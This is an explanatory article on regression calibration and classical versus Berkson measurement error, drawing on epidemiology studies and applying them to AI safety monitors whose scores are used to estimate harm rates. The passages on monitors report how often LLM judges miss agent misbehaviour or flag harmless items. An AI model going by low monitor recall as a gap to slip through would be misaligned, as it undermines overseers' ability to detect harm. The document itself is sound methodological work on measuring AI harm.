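# Regression calibration for model-predicted exposures, and whether AI monitor scores can stand in for true harm rates

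## Monitor scores, true harm and two kinds of measurement error

Regression calibration is a statistical method for studies that have only an error-prone measurement, or a model's prediction, of an explanatory variable. Epidemiologists use it for quantities such as diet, radiation dose and air pollution, which they can seldom observe directly for every participant. The method replaces each measured or predicted value with the expected true value, given that value and the other variables in the analysis, and then fits the intended regression. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found regression calibration to be the most common way of correcting an association between an exposure and a health outcome for measurement error.

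AI developers and researchers now produce data with a similar defect. They use one language model to score each of another model's conversations or actions, because there are too many for people to read. From the scores they estimate how often harm occurs, whether one model is worse than another, and what correlates with harm. People have usually checked only a few dozen or a few hundred of the scores. Whether the epidemiologists' correction would help depends on the kind of error in the scores. Measurement-error theory has two basic models, classical error and Berkson error, with very different consequences.

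### What a monitor produces

An AI monitor, or grader, is a model that reads an item and rates how likely or how serious harm is. The item may be a conversation, a single reply, or the full run of an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor a user's request and another model's solution, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict on misbehaviour; in a second format, the monitor must also quote its evidence. The judge in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) grades harmfulness from 1 to 10. Any such output is a monitor score, S. A "yes" verdict, or a score above a chosen threshold, is a flag.

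True harm, H, equals 1 if the item is harmful by the reference standard and 0 if it is not. The reference standard is usually careful human review, but reviewers can disagree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who contradict them, had one expert label 320 responses and a second expert independently label 100 of them. On one code, "claim outcome", the two experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The language-model judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the first expert. So part of what looks like monitor error may be uncertainty about the category itself, and a correction that moves scores towards H will also reproduce any errors in H.

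Even a larger study can have few human labels. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. One scale, "reality distortion potential", measured a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs. The researchers compared the model's ratings with 350 human ratings, drawn from only 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%.

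Even these human ratings measure only potential harm. Transcripts seldom show what a user valued or later did, so Sharma and colleagues could identify actual harm only when users mentioned it.

Labelled samples can be small for several reasons. Review takes time and often expertise. Privacy rules limit what people may read, and in the Claude study automated classifiers processed the transcripts without human review of the raw text. Some items have no clear answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) started with 50 hand-labelled conversations from each of four countries and kept 194 after dropping the ambiguous ones. Harm is also rare. Opus 4.5 classified 0.076% of conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, and at that rate a random sample of 50 would contain 0.04 cases on average.

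Sharma and colleagues went on to compute all three kinds of downstream statistic that people usually derive from monitor scores:

- a rate, such as the 0.076% just mentioned;
- a comparison, such as moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle against less than 1% in software development, or a rise in users' feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025;
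- an association, which a regression would express as a slope: in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe ratings received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

When we estimate or compare harm rates, harm is the outcome. In the thumbs-up analysis, harm is the exposure, H, and the user's verdict is the outcome, Y. The covariates, Z, might include the topic and the month. The theory of classical and Berkson error developed around errors in the exposure, so it applies most directly to the slope of Y on H.

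### Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision

A table of counts completely describes the errors of a monitor that either flags a conversation or doesn't. The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

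Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 575, or 14%.

The flagged share is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation, which in the present terms reads:

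flagged share = sensitivity × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate)

With these numbers, the flag rate is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0575. Most flags come from the second term because harmless conversations are so numerous.

Real monitors differ widely on all three measures. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and found miss rates from below 0.1 to about 0.7. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for a judge monitoring agents that handle customers' transactions. A classifier can also have high sensitivity but poor precision. *How People Use ChatGPT* used a classifier to sort conversations by purpose rather than harm. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that people had labelled "expressing", but only 35% of those it put in that class belonged there.

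Precision depends on how common harm is, so a precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. Half the items in AutoMonitor-Bench are misbehaviour by design. The monitor in the table has a precision of 14%, but on an even mix like that it would have a precision of 94% with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the score given the truth, while precision describes the truth given the score. Similarly, classical error describes how the measurement varies given the true value, and Berkson error describes how the true value varies given the measurement.

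### Classical error

The classical model describes a measurement that scatters around the truth:

W = X + U

The recorded value W is the true exposure X plus noise U, which has mean zero and is independent of X. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains that the standard source of this noise is an imprecise instrument, whose repeated readings on the same person vary around that person's true value. Because U is independent of X, var(W) = var(X) + var(U), so recorded values vary more than true ones.

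Suppose the outcome follows a straight line, Y = α + βX + ε, and the noise U is unrelated to ε. Epidemiologists call such error non-differential, because W then carries no information about Y beyond what X already carries. A researcher who has only W fits a line of Y on W, and the least-squares slope is cov(Y, W) / var(W). The covariance equals β × var(X), since the noise in W has nothing to do with Y. The variance in the denominator still includes the noise. Hence:

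estimated slope = β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction is the attenuation factor, which some authors call the reliability ratio. If noise and truth have equal variances, it is one half, and the estimated slope is half the true slope. This happens because the people recorded at 10 units above the average include some with high exposure and some whose reading happened to come out high. If the values are also normally distributed, these people's true exposure is on average 5 units above the mean, so their outcomes rise by only half as much as the recorded value would suggest.

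Measurement noise can weaken an association by half or more. In *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023) estimated attenuation factors from the agreement between repeat measurements of the same participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The factor was 0.52 for red blood cell distribution width, a routine blood measure, and 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The median was 0.35 for dietary variables, which were based on people's recall of the past 24 hours, and 0.85 for imaging measures, which were much more consistent. When the researchers corrected three blood measures for this noise, the associations of all three with mortality became stronger.

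Classical error in a single exposure therefore pulls the estimate towards zero, and a test for "no association" remains valid but loses power. However, imprecisely measured covariates in the same model can push the estimate in any direction, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. In logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, the attenuation factor is only an approximation. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation holds when the effect is small to moderate, the error is small, or both.

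### Berkson error

In the Berkson model the truth scatters around the recorded value:

X = W + U

Here U has mean zero and is independent of W. The textbook case comes from occupational health, where researchers cannot measure every worker's exposure to dust, so they assign each worker the mean exposure for their job. Individual welders breathe in more or less dust than the welders' mean, but these deviations average zero within the group. The assigned values vary *less* than the true ones, since var(X) = var(W) + var(U).

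Substituting X = W + U into the straight-line model gives

Y = α + βW + (βU + ε)

The terms in the bracket, which the regression on W leaves unexplained, are uncorrelated with W, so least squares still recovers β. Suppose packers have a mean exposure of 2 units and welders 6, and each unit lowers lung function by 3 points. The groups' average lung function then differs by 12 points over a gap of 4 units, which gives the correct 3 points per unit because individual deviations cancel within each group average. However, the term βU adds scatter, so the study needs more people to reach the same certainty.

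Regression calibration relies on this result. It replaces each measured value with the expected true value given what the researcher observed, so the remaining error is Berkson error. But the argument depends on conditions that real data often don't meet.

Group means avoid bias in the slope only if they are exact. In *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, Butland, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) show that an inexact average also introduces classical error. They simulated regions of 25 grid squares, using the average from each region's pollution measuring stations in place of local values. The estimated health effect had little bias with 5 or 10 stations per region, but with one station it shrank by 6% for urban ozone and by 38% for rural nitrogen dioxide on a logarithmic scale.

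A mixture of Berkson and classical error can be modeled with a hidden value L between the true value X and the recorded value W. Then X = L + U_b and W = L + U_c, where U_b is the Berkson error and U_c is the classical error. In a linear model with one exposure, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by var(L) / (var(L) + var(U_c)), so only the classical error biases it.

Bias is harder to predict in models with two exposures. Evangelopoulos, Katsouyanni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, simulated deaths that depended on both fine particles and nitrogen dioxide. Purely classical error biased the coefficients downwards by 10% to 25%. Berkson error biased them by −8% to +8%, and mixtures of the two by −1% to −27%. Because the largest bias came from a mixture, researchers cannot assume that a mixture's bias falls between those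 of its two components. Part of the effect of the pollutant with more error also tended to appear in the coefficient of the pollutant with less.

**Non-linear models.** Suppose disease rises with the square of the true dose X. Among people with assigned dose W, the average of X² is W² + var(U). If var(U) is the same at every dose, it shifts only the intercept. If it grows with the dose, as it often does, it distorts the estimated curve. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* reports a radiation simulation with a linear-quadratic dose effect. Even after ordinary regression calibration, the estimated excess risk at 1 gray was off by about 60% when Berkson errors were large. In the other settings the bias stayed under 30%.

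**Confounders.** Boe and colleagues also require that the Berkson error be uncorrelated with the confounders, the variables that influence both exposure and outcome. Suppose older workers get the dustier tasks within every job, and age itself affects lung function. The researcher correctly adjusts for age. But age also predicts the deviation U, so the age coefficient absorbs part of the effect of dust. Because age also correlates with the assigned exposure, the exposure coefficient shifts to compensate. For example, if assigned exposure and age each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the covariance between U and age is 0.3, the slope on assigned exposure is 0.8β, a fifth too small, even though U is unrelated to W.

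### An air-pollution study of both error types

Goldman, Mulholland and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology*, added the same amounts of both kinds of error to the same data. They treated Atlanta's daily carbon monoxide record for 1999 to 2004 as the truth and related it to 166,950 emergency visits for cardiovascular disease. The risk ratio was 1.0139 per part per million, or about 1.4% more visits. To make the amounts of error realistic, they based them on how much readings from different measuring stations disagreed for each of twelve pollutants. They then simulated 1,000 series with added error for every pollutant and error type.

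Classical-type error lowered the estimated excess risk per unit by 18% to 92%, while Berkson-type error raised it by 2% to 31%. Nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide had the largest amounts of error in the study. At the amount typical of nitrogen dioxide, the estimated risk ratio was 1.0011 with classical-type error and 1.0182 with Berkson-type error.

The upward bias is consistent with the derivation above, because Goldman and colleagues defined both errors on a logarithmic scale, which suits pollution data. On that scale, a recorded value of 4 is as likely to mean a true value of 8 as a true value of 2, and the average of those is 5. The error therefore has mean zero in logarithms but a positive mean in the units of the regression, so each recorded unit corresponds to more than one true unit on average. When the researchers tried error types between the two extremes, the bias per unit vanished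 where the error in ordinary units was unrelated to the recorded value, which is the Berkson condition on the scale the regression uses.

The results also depended on the unit of exposure. Epidemiologists often report risk per interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. On that scale, classical-type error reduced the estimated excess risk by 18% to 86%. Berkson-type error also reduced it, by 5% to 34%, because assigned values are less spread out than true ones, which narrows the interquartile range.

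We therefore cannot correct an estimate, or even tell which way it is wrong, from the size of the errors alone. Goldman and colleagues could set the error type in their simulations, but they could only speculate that differences between places in real station data, the bigger source of error, are closer to the Berkson kind.

### Which kind of error a monitor score has

The error in a raw monitor score is usually of neither kind. Classical error must be independent of the truth, which is nearly impossible when the truth is yes or no. A score between 0 and 1 can only be right or too low on a harmful item, where H is 1, and right or too high on a harmless item, where H is 0. The error is therefore negatively correlated with the truth.

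The invented table shows how this affects a slope. In the table, 13.9% of flagged conversations and 0.2% of unflagged ones are harmful. If an outcome depends only on true harm, the difference in its average between the two groups is therefore 13.7% of the true effect. For example, if the thumbs-up rate were 20 points higher in harmful conversations than in harmless ones, it would be only 2.7 points higher in flagged conversations than in unflagged ones. The classical formula would undercorrect, because dividing the observed difference by var(H) / var(S), which is 18% here, would recover only three quarters of the true effect.

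Repeating the measurement, as UK Biobank did, would not justify the classical approach either. Boe and colleagues allow replicates as validation data only where the measurement is unbiased and its error is random. A monitor that scores a joke as a threat will probably do so again on a second run, so close agreement between the two runs would be little evidence of accuracy.

The Berkson property fails for a different reason. It requires the items with a given score to have an average true value equal to that score. A flag counts as 1, so every flagged item would have to be harmful, but in the table only 14% are. A grade of 8 out of 10 is not on the same scale as H. A model fitted to true values comes closer, since its predictions tend to be too high for low true values and too low for high ones. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* treats this pattern as Berkson-type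 error. But a language model that was only prompted to grade from 1 to 10 has not been fitted to true values.

The error is different if the score is an accurate probability of harm, meaning that 30% of items scored 0.3 are harmful, 5% of items scored 0.05 are harmful, and so on. For an item scored 0.3, the error H − S is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, so its mean is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The same holds at every other score, so true harm varies around the score with a mean error of zero.

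A calibrated score S has a weaker form of the Berkson property. Full Berkson error is independent of the recorded value, but when the true value H is yes or no, its variance at a given score is S(1 − S), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a score of 0.01. The weaker form is enough for a linear regression. If the average outcome is α + βH and the error is non-differential, the average outcome at a given score is α + βS, so the slope is still β. Standard errors need a method that allows the variance to differ across scores.

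In logistic regression, by contrast, the fitted coefficient on the score generally differs from the coefficient on true harm, even when every score is a correct probability. Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of harmless items and 50% of harmful ones. Half the items with a score of 0.5 are harmful, so the outcome occurs in 30% of them. But a logistic curve that passes through 10% at a score of 0 and 50% at a score of 1 gives 25% at 0.5.

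The property no longer holds once a threshold is applied to the scores. If every conversation has a score of 0.01 and one in a hundred is harmful, the scores are correct, but counting only conversations that score above 0.5 gives an estimated harm rate of zero.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In machine learning, a score is calibrated if items with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive 30% of the time, and likewise for other scores. Regression calibration is a two-step procedure. The researcher estimates the expected true exposure given the measurement and the covariates, then fits the outcome regression with that estimate in place of the measurement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses "rate calibration" to mean how close OpenAI's forecast of a misbehaviour rate is to the rate after release. The same graders measure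 both rates, so the two could agree perfectly even if the graders were wrong about each.

Regression calibration is linked to calibration in the machine-learning sense when the exposure is true harm. If harm is a yes-or-no variable, its expected value is the probability of harm, so the first step of regression calibration produces that probability. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that uses a similar quantity, the expected human label given the judge's score, which it learns from the human-labelled items.

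A score can be calibrated over all traffic but miscalibrated in every part of it. Suppose half the items with a score of 0.3 are conversations about code, of which 10% are harmful, and the other half are about personal matters, of which 50% are harmful. Overall, 30% are harmful, so the score is calibrated in the machine-learning sense. But the error depends on the topic, and if the topic also influences the outcome, this is the same confounder problem as in the example of older workers with dustier tasks. Regression calibration therefore needs m(S, Z), the probability of harm given the covariates of the outcome model and not just the score. Here, that probability is 0.1 for code and 0.5 for personal matters.

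## How regression calibration works

Regression calibration goes back to a 1982 paper by the biostatistician R. L. Prentice on survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as a diagnosis. According to the statistician Young Truong, Prentice's motivating example related thyroid cancer to gamma radiation.

Two groups of researchers developed the idea further around 1990, according to *Approximate and Pseudo-Likelihood Analysis for Logistic Regression Using External Validation Data* (Lyles and Kupper, 2012). Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman fitted the regression with the error-prone measurement and then applied a correction factor to the coefficient. Carroll and Stefanski instead replaced each measurement with the expected true exposure before fitting the regression. The two approaches tend to agree when the error is additive. When the error is multiplicative, so that readings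 are off by a percentage, Lyles and Kupper prefer Carroll and Stefanski's approach.

In 1990, Rosner, Spiegelman and Willett published an early application to diet and breast cancer. Correction raised the relative risk for an extra 25 g of alcohol from 1.33 to 1.62 and lowered that for an extra 10 g of saturated fat from 0.94 to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.20). They concluded that measurement error could not explain why the study found no substantial harm from saturated fat.

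### The four steps

As before, X is the true exposure, W its measurement, Y the outcome and Z the covariates. For a monitor, X is true harm H and W is the score S.

1. In the labelled sample, regress X on W and Z. The fitted model estimates E(X | W, Z), the average true exposure among people with that measurement and those covariates.
2. Use the model to compute this expected value for everyone in the main study.
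3. Fit the outcome model with the computed value in place of X, together with Z.
4. Compute standard errors that reflect the uncertainty of both fits.

Boe and colleagues applied these steps to study how potassium intake relates to hypertension in the Hispanic Community Health Study/Study of Latinos, which follows 16,415 adults in four US cities. Participants reported what they ate in two 24-hour recalls, and a subgroup of 485 also gave urine samples, which reflect potassium intake with random error but no systematic error. The calibration model predicted the urine-based value from reported intake, age, sex, income, body mass index and other covariates. This prediction then replaced reported intake in the outcome model for the whole study.

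The first step does not use the outcome, so the labelled sample need not contain it.

Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe a shortcut for when there is a single mismeasured exposure and the calibration model is linear. The researcher fits the outcome model with W and divides the coefficient on W by λ, the coefficient on W in the calibration model. This gives exactly the same estimate as fitting the outcome model with the calibrated value, because the calibrated value is λW plus terms that the intercept and the coefficients on Z absorb.

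### Why the method recovers the slope

Suppose the average outcome follows a straight line:

E(Y | X, Z) = α + βX + γZ

If W carries no information about Y beyond X and Z, the same line holds at every value of W. The researcher does not observe X, but can average both sides over the people who share a given W and Z:

E(Y | W, Z) = α + β E(X | W, Z) + γZ

Writing m(W, Z) for the expected true exposure, this becomes

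E(Y | W, Z) = α + β m(W, Z) + γZ

This is a linear regression on m(W, Z) and Z in which the coefficient on m(W, Z) is β, so least squares recovers the true slope. W must help predict X, because otherwise m would depend on Z alone, and in a linear calibration model least squares could not separate β from γ.

Nothing in this derivation requires the error in W to be classical or Berkson. Regression calibration is therefore a candidate for monitor scores, whose errors are usually of neither kind. It does rest on five premises:

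1. **Correct calibration model.** The fitted m(W, Z) must equal the true average of X at each combination of W and Z. If the outcome model uses the logarithm of the exposure, the calibration model must predict the logarithm too, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average.
2. **Non-differential error.** Given X and Z, W must carry no further information about Y. A monitor would break this premise if it raised its score because the user had complained, and the complaint was the outcome.
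3. **The same covariates in both models.** The calibration model must include the covariates of the outcome model, and vice versa.
4. **Transport.** The calibration must hold in the data that the researcher wants to correct. A random subsample of those data normally ensures this, while labels from an earlier AI model may not.
5. **Uncertainty carried through.** The standard errors must allow for error in the estimated calibration. This premise affects the confidence interval and not the slope itself.

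The first premise also concerns the labels. Boe and colleagues allow a reference measurement with purely random error, such as urinary potassium, because its expected value given W and Z is the same as that of X. Neither yes-or-no labels nor monitor scores can have purely random error. Suppose reviewers mark 90% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones as harmful, regardless of the score. A calibration fitted to their labels estimates 0.02 + 0.88m instead of m, so the estimated slope is β/0.88, about 14% too large. *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* (Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott, 1997) derives the bias that an imperfect reference causes in relative risks from logistic regression.

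The premises can be hard to check with a small labelled sample. Horick, Weller and colleagues (2005), in *Home Endotoxin Exposure and Wheeze in Infants*, studied endotoxin, a bacterial substance that inflames the airways when inhaled. They had floor-dust samples from 404 Boston homes, but air samples from only 93 of them. To test for non-differential error, they added the dust level to a model of wheeze that already contained the airborne level. The dust level did not significantly improve the model (p = 0.46), but the test had little power because only 34 infants, nine of them cases, had the necessary data.

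Horick and colleagues also found that the relation between dust and wheeze was not linear over the full range, and they dropped the homes with the most extreme dust levels. In the remaining homes, the relative risk was 1.45 per interquartile range of dust (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). After correction, it was 5.56 per interquartile range of airborne endotoxin (interval 1.19 to 26.0).

### A worked example with yes-or-no harm

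When the exposure is true harm, β is the difference in the average outcome between harmful and harmless items. If the outcome is also yes or no, β is a risk difference. Without covariates, the straight-line assumption always holds, because a line can pass through any two averages. With covariates, the risk difference must be the same at every value of Z, or the model must let it vary. Under the first four premises, regression calibration recovers the risk difference exactly, apart from sampling error.

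Suppose that 1% of conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It is right about 9,881 conversations, an accuracy of 98.8%. (A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900.)

Suppose also that users abandon 10% of harmless conversations and 50% of harmful ones, and that within each group they abandon flagged and unflagged conversations at the same rate. The true slope is then 40 percentage points.

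| | Conversations | Harmful | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 179 | 44.7% | 27.9% |
| Not flagged | 9,821 | 0.2% | 10.1% |

Regressing abandonment on the flag, coded as 1 or 0, gives a slope of 27.9 − 10.1 = 17.8 points. This is 0.445 times the true slope, because the probability of harm differs between the flagged and unflagged groups by 44.5 points rather than 100.

Regression calibration replaces the 1 and the 0 with the two probabilities of harm, 0.447 and 0.002. The 17.8-point difference in abandonment now corresponds to a 0.445 difference in exposure, so the estimated effect of harm on abandonment is 17.8 / 0.445 = 40 points.

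A monitor's accuracy is a poor indicator of how much its errors shrink the slope. The monitor in the earlier table had a false-positive rate of 5% and was about 95% accurate, but the slope on its flag was only 0.137 times the true slope.

### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

The derivation depends on the regression fitting a straight line. Logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios, fits a curve, so regression calibration is only approximate for it, as the earlier example of items with a score of 0.5 showed.

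In the worked example, the odds of abandonment are 1 to 1 for harmful conversations and 1 to 9 for harmless ones, so the true odds ratio is 9. A logistic regression on the two harm probabilities gives an estimate of about 16. The approximation is much better when the effect is weaker. If users abandoned 12% of harmful conversations instead of 50%, the true odds ratio would be 1.23 and the estimate 1.24.

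Boe and colleagues expect little remaining bias when the outcome is rare, the effect is modest, or the error is small. Boe and Shaw (2021), in *An Augmented Likelihood Approach for the Discrete Proportional Hazards Model*, likewise report good performance for modest effects and rare events. Lyles and Kupper note that the justification for rare outcomes assumes normally distributed measurement error.

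Yes-or-no harm does not meet that condition. When an outcome is rare, logistic regression treats its risk as proportional to exp(βX). If X is normally distributed around m with the same variance σ² everywhere, the average of exp(βX) is exp(βm + β²σ²/2). The second term is constant and shifts only the intercept, so the coefficient on m is still β. If X is either 0 or 1, the average is 1 + m(exp(β) − 1), which is a straight line in m. Suppose users abandoned 0.1% of harmless conversations and 0.9% of harmful ones. The outcome would be rare and the true odds ratio about 9, but the calibrated logistic regression would give about 30.

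When the model has no covariates, the researcher can avoid this problem by fitting a linear regression on the calibrated score and computing the odds ratio afterwards. In the original example, the intercept gives the 10% risk for harmless conversations, and the intercept plus the slope gives the 50% risk for harmful ones. These risks give the correct odds ratio of 9.

The size of the measurement error matters for continuous exposures too. Lyles and Kupper related wheeze to metalworking fluid exposure in 1,040 car-industry workers, using exposure measurements from a separate group of 83. Regression calibration agreed well with two more elaborate methods, which they expected because the measurement error was small. But in simulations that varied the size of the effect and the error, they found considerable potential for bias.

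In Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event, a calibrated probability can also become wrong over time. Cox regression estimates hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur among people who have not yet had one. Suppose harm makes users cancel a service sooner. At the start, 44.7% of the users with a flagged conversation have experienced harm, but this share falls as harmed users leave faster than the others, so the original harm probability becomes too high for those who remain. The share hardly changes if the effect is modest or few users cancel.

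### Why the covariates must match

If a researcher leaves a covariate out of the calibration model, the error in the calibrated exposure can correlate with that covariate, as in the earlier example of older workers who get the dustier tasks. If the researcher includes the covariate in the calibration model but not in the outcome model, the estimated effect of the calibrated exposure includes some of the covariate's own effect on the outcome.

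Boe and colleagues simulated both mistakes with 2,500 participants, 250 of whom had a reference measurement, and a true odds ratio of 1.5. Without any correction, the log odds ratio was 50% too low on average. Correct regression calibration reduced the bias to 0.3%. Omitting one confounder from the calibration model left the estimate 10% too low, and omitting the same confounder from the outcome model made the estimate 125% too high. Part of that 125% is ordinary confounding, because by a linear approximation, leaving out this variable would bias the estimate upwards by about 46% even with the true exposure.

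They then deliberately made the second mistake in the potassium study. With the same covariates in both models, the odds ratio of hypertension for a 20% increase in potassium intake was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.96. When they dropped dietary supplement use from the outcome model but kept it in the calibration model, the odds ratio was 0.90 (0.75 to 1.07), and the association was no longer statistically significant.

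No single calibration suits every analysis. Suppose an AI developer publishes a harm probability for each conversation, based on the monitor score and the topic. That probability suits a regression that adjusts for topic. If a researcher also adjusts for the user's country, and country helps predict harm beyond the score and topic, the calibration has to include country too.

Boe and colleagues allow an extra variable in the calibration model but not in the outcome model if it adds no information about the outcome beyond the true exposure and the other covariates. Their example is whether a participant reported a weekday's or a weekend's diet. The equivalent for a monitor might be which of two versions scored the conversation, if the developer assigned the versions at random.

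### When a calibration covariate is a mediator

The matching rule creates a problem when a covariate is a mediator, a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome. For example, people report their energy intake inaccurately, and body mass index (BMI) greatly improves predictions of it. But eating more can raise BMI, which can raise the risk of disease. Including BMI in the outcome model therefore removes the part of the effect that works through body weight, while leaving it out breaks the matching rule.

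Boe and colleagues recommend a method by Douglas Midthune, one of the paper's authors. It keeps BMI in the outcome model and then adds the missing part back:

total effect = β_X + β_M × γ_X

Here β_X and β_M are the coefficients on calibrated energy intake and BMI in the outcome model. The researcher estimates γ_X, the effect of energy intake on BMI, in the labelled sample. The formula is exact in linear models and approximate in logistic regression.

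The choice made a large difference in the Hispanic Community Health Study, where the outcome was having at least one of four metabolic risk factors, such as hypertension. For a 20% increase in energy intake, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.47 to 1.53) with BMI in the outcome model, 3.76 (3.06 to 4.62) without it, and 1.52 (1.01 to 2.27) with Midthune's method.

A user's angry reply could pose the same dilemma in monitor data. The reply helps identify harmful conversations, but it may also be a step between the harm and the user's decision to leave.

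### Standard errors that include the first fit

Ordinary software treats the calibrated exposure as exact data, so the standard errors it reports are generally too small. In the potassium study, the standard error of the coefficient was 0.59 before correction and 0.66 after. This difference had little effect on the confidence interval, but the difference is larger when the labelled sample is smaller. In the simulation by Boe and colleagues, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time.

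The bootstrap is usually the easiest remedy. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeats both fits on it. After 1,000 or more rounds, the spread of the estimates measures their uncertainty. In the simulation, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 95.4% of the time. Boe, Lumley and Shaw (2022) note in *Practical considerations for sandwich variance estimation in two-stage regression settings* that each round should resample the labelled and unlabelled participants separately, a step researchers often overlook.

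They also provide software for a faster alternative, the method of stacked equations. Each of the two fits solves a set of equations, and the method treats them as one system. The variance of all the coefficients is then

V = A⁻¹ B (A⁻¹)ᵀ / N

where N is the number of participants, A contains the average derivatives of the equations with respect to the coefficients, and B measures how much the equations vary between participants. One block of A describes how the outcome equations respond to a change in the calibration coefficients. Through this block, uncertainty in the calibration enters the standard error of β.

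When the researcher corrects by division, an approximate formula shows the two sources of uncertainty:

var(corrected slope) ≈ var(b) / λ² + b² var(λ) / λ⁴

Here b is the uncorrected slope. The first term is the main study's uncertainty, magnified by the correction, and the second is the uncertainty from the calibration. Peng (2020), in *A Review of Measurement Error Bias-Correction in Nutritional Epidemiology*, warns that standard errors from such approximations can be far too small, and prefers the bootstrap.

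Boe and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how large a labelled sample should be. If the correlation between X and W is 0.4 and the main study has 90% power, 552 labelled participants keep the calibration's contribution to about a tenth of the main study's. For the flag in the worked example, where the correlation is 0.59, the calculation gives 194. But 194 random conversations would contain three or four flags on average, too few to estimate the flag's precision.

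The calculation fails because it assumes that the variance of true values around their prediction is the same at every value of W. In the example, the variance of true harm is 0.247 among flagged conversations and 0.002 among the rest. Using these variances in the formula gives a required sample of about 7,300.

### Cox regression on covariates extracted by AI

*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) adapts regression calibration to data that language models and similar tools extract from medical records. Commercial vendors that sell such data typically check a sample of the extracted values against human reading, but the buyer receives only the extracted values and some accuracy figures. Without the human-labelled sample, the buyer cannot do the first step of regression calibration.

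Sondhi proposes that the vendor carry it out instead. The vendor regresses each true covariate on all the extracted covariates together and reports the slopes as a matrix, B. Its off-diagonal entries capture links between the errors, for example if the AI tends to overestimate the age of treated patients. The researcher fits an ordinary Cox regression to the extracted data, obtains the coefficients β*, and computes

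corrected coefficients = (Bᵀ)⁻¹ β*

With a single covariate, the correction divides the uncorrected coefficient by λ. Two extraction systems with the same sensitivity and precision can have different slope matrices, so the accuracy figures that vendors usually report can't replace an estimate of the slope matrix.

The method assumes non-differential error, a linear calibration, and event times measured without error. Even when these assumptions hold, it is approximate. Sondhi proves that the remaining bias shrinks as extraction becomes more accurate, but the researcher cannot estimate that bias from the data.

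Sondhi tested the correction on 500 simulated datasets, each with 1,500 patients in the main study and 300 in the vendor's sample. A shared hidden factor made the errors in the four covariates depend on one another. Coverage in the table is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient.

| Covariate | True coefficient | Bias before | Bias after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
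|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous 1 | 0.60 | −0.114 | −0.029 | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Continuous 2 | −0.40 | −0.008 | 0.020 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Yes/no 1 | 0.50 | −0.256 | −0.015 | 3.8% | 94.4% |
| Yes/no 2 | −0.35 | 0.121 | 0.012 | 50.0% | 95.2% |

The correction removed most of the bias, except for the second continuous covariate, which had almost none to begin with. The coverage figures after correction account for uncertainty in B. When Sondhi treated B as exact, coverage was 82% to 92%.

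A second simulation made the calibration increasingly non-linear while holding the total amount of error constant. Coverage for the first continuous covariate fell from 95.6% in the mildest setting to 81.2% in the most severe. Coverage for the two yes-or-no covariates was only about 88% even in the mildest setting. Sondhi attributes this to the linear calibration, which can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. This is a concern for monitors because true harm is a yes-or-no exposure.

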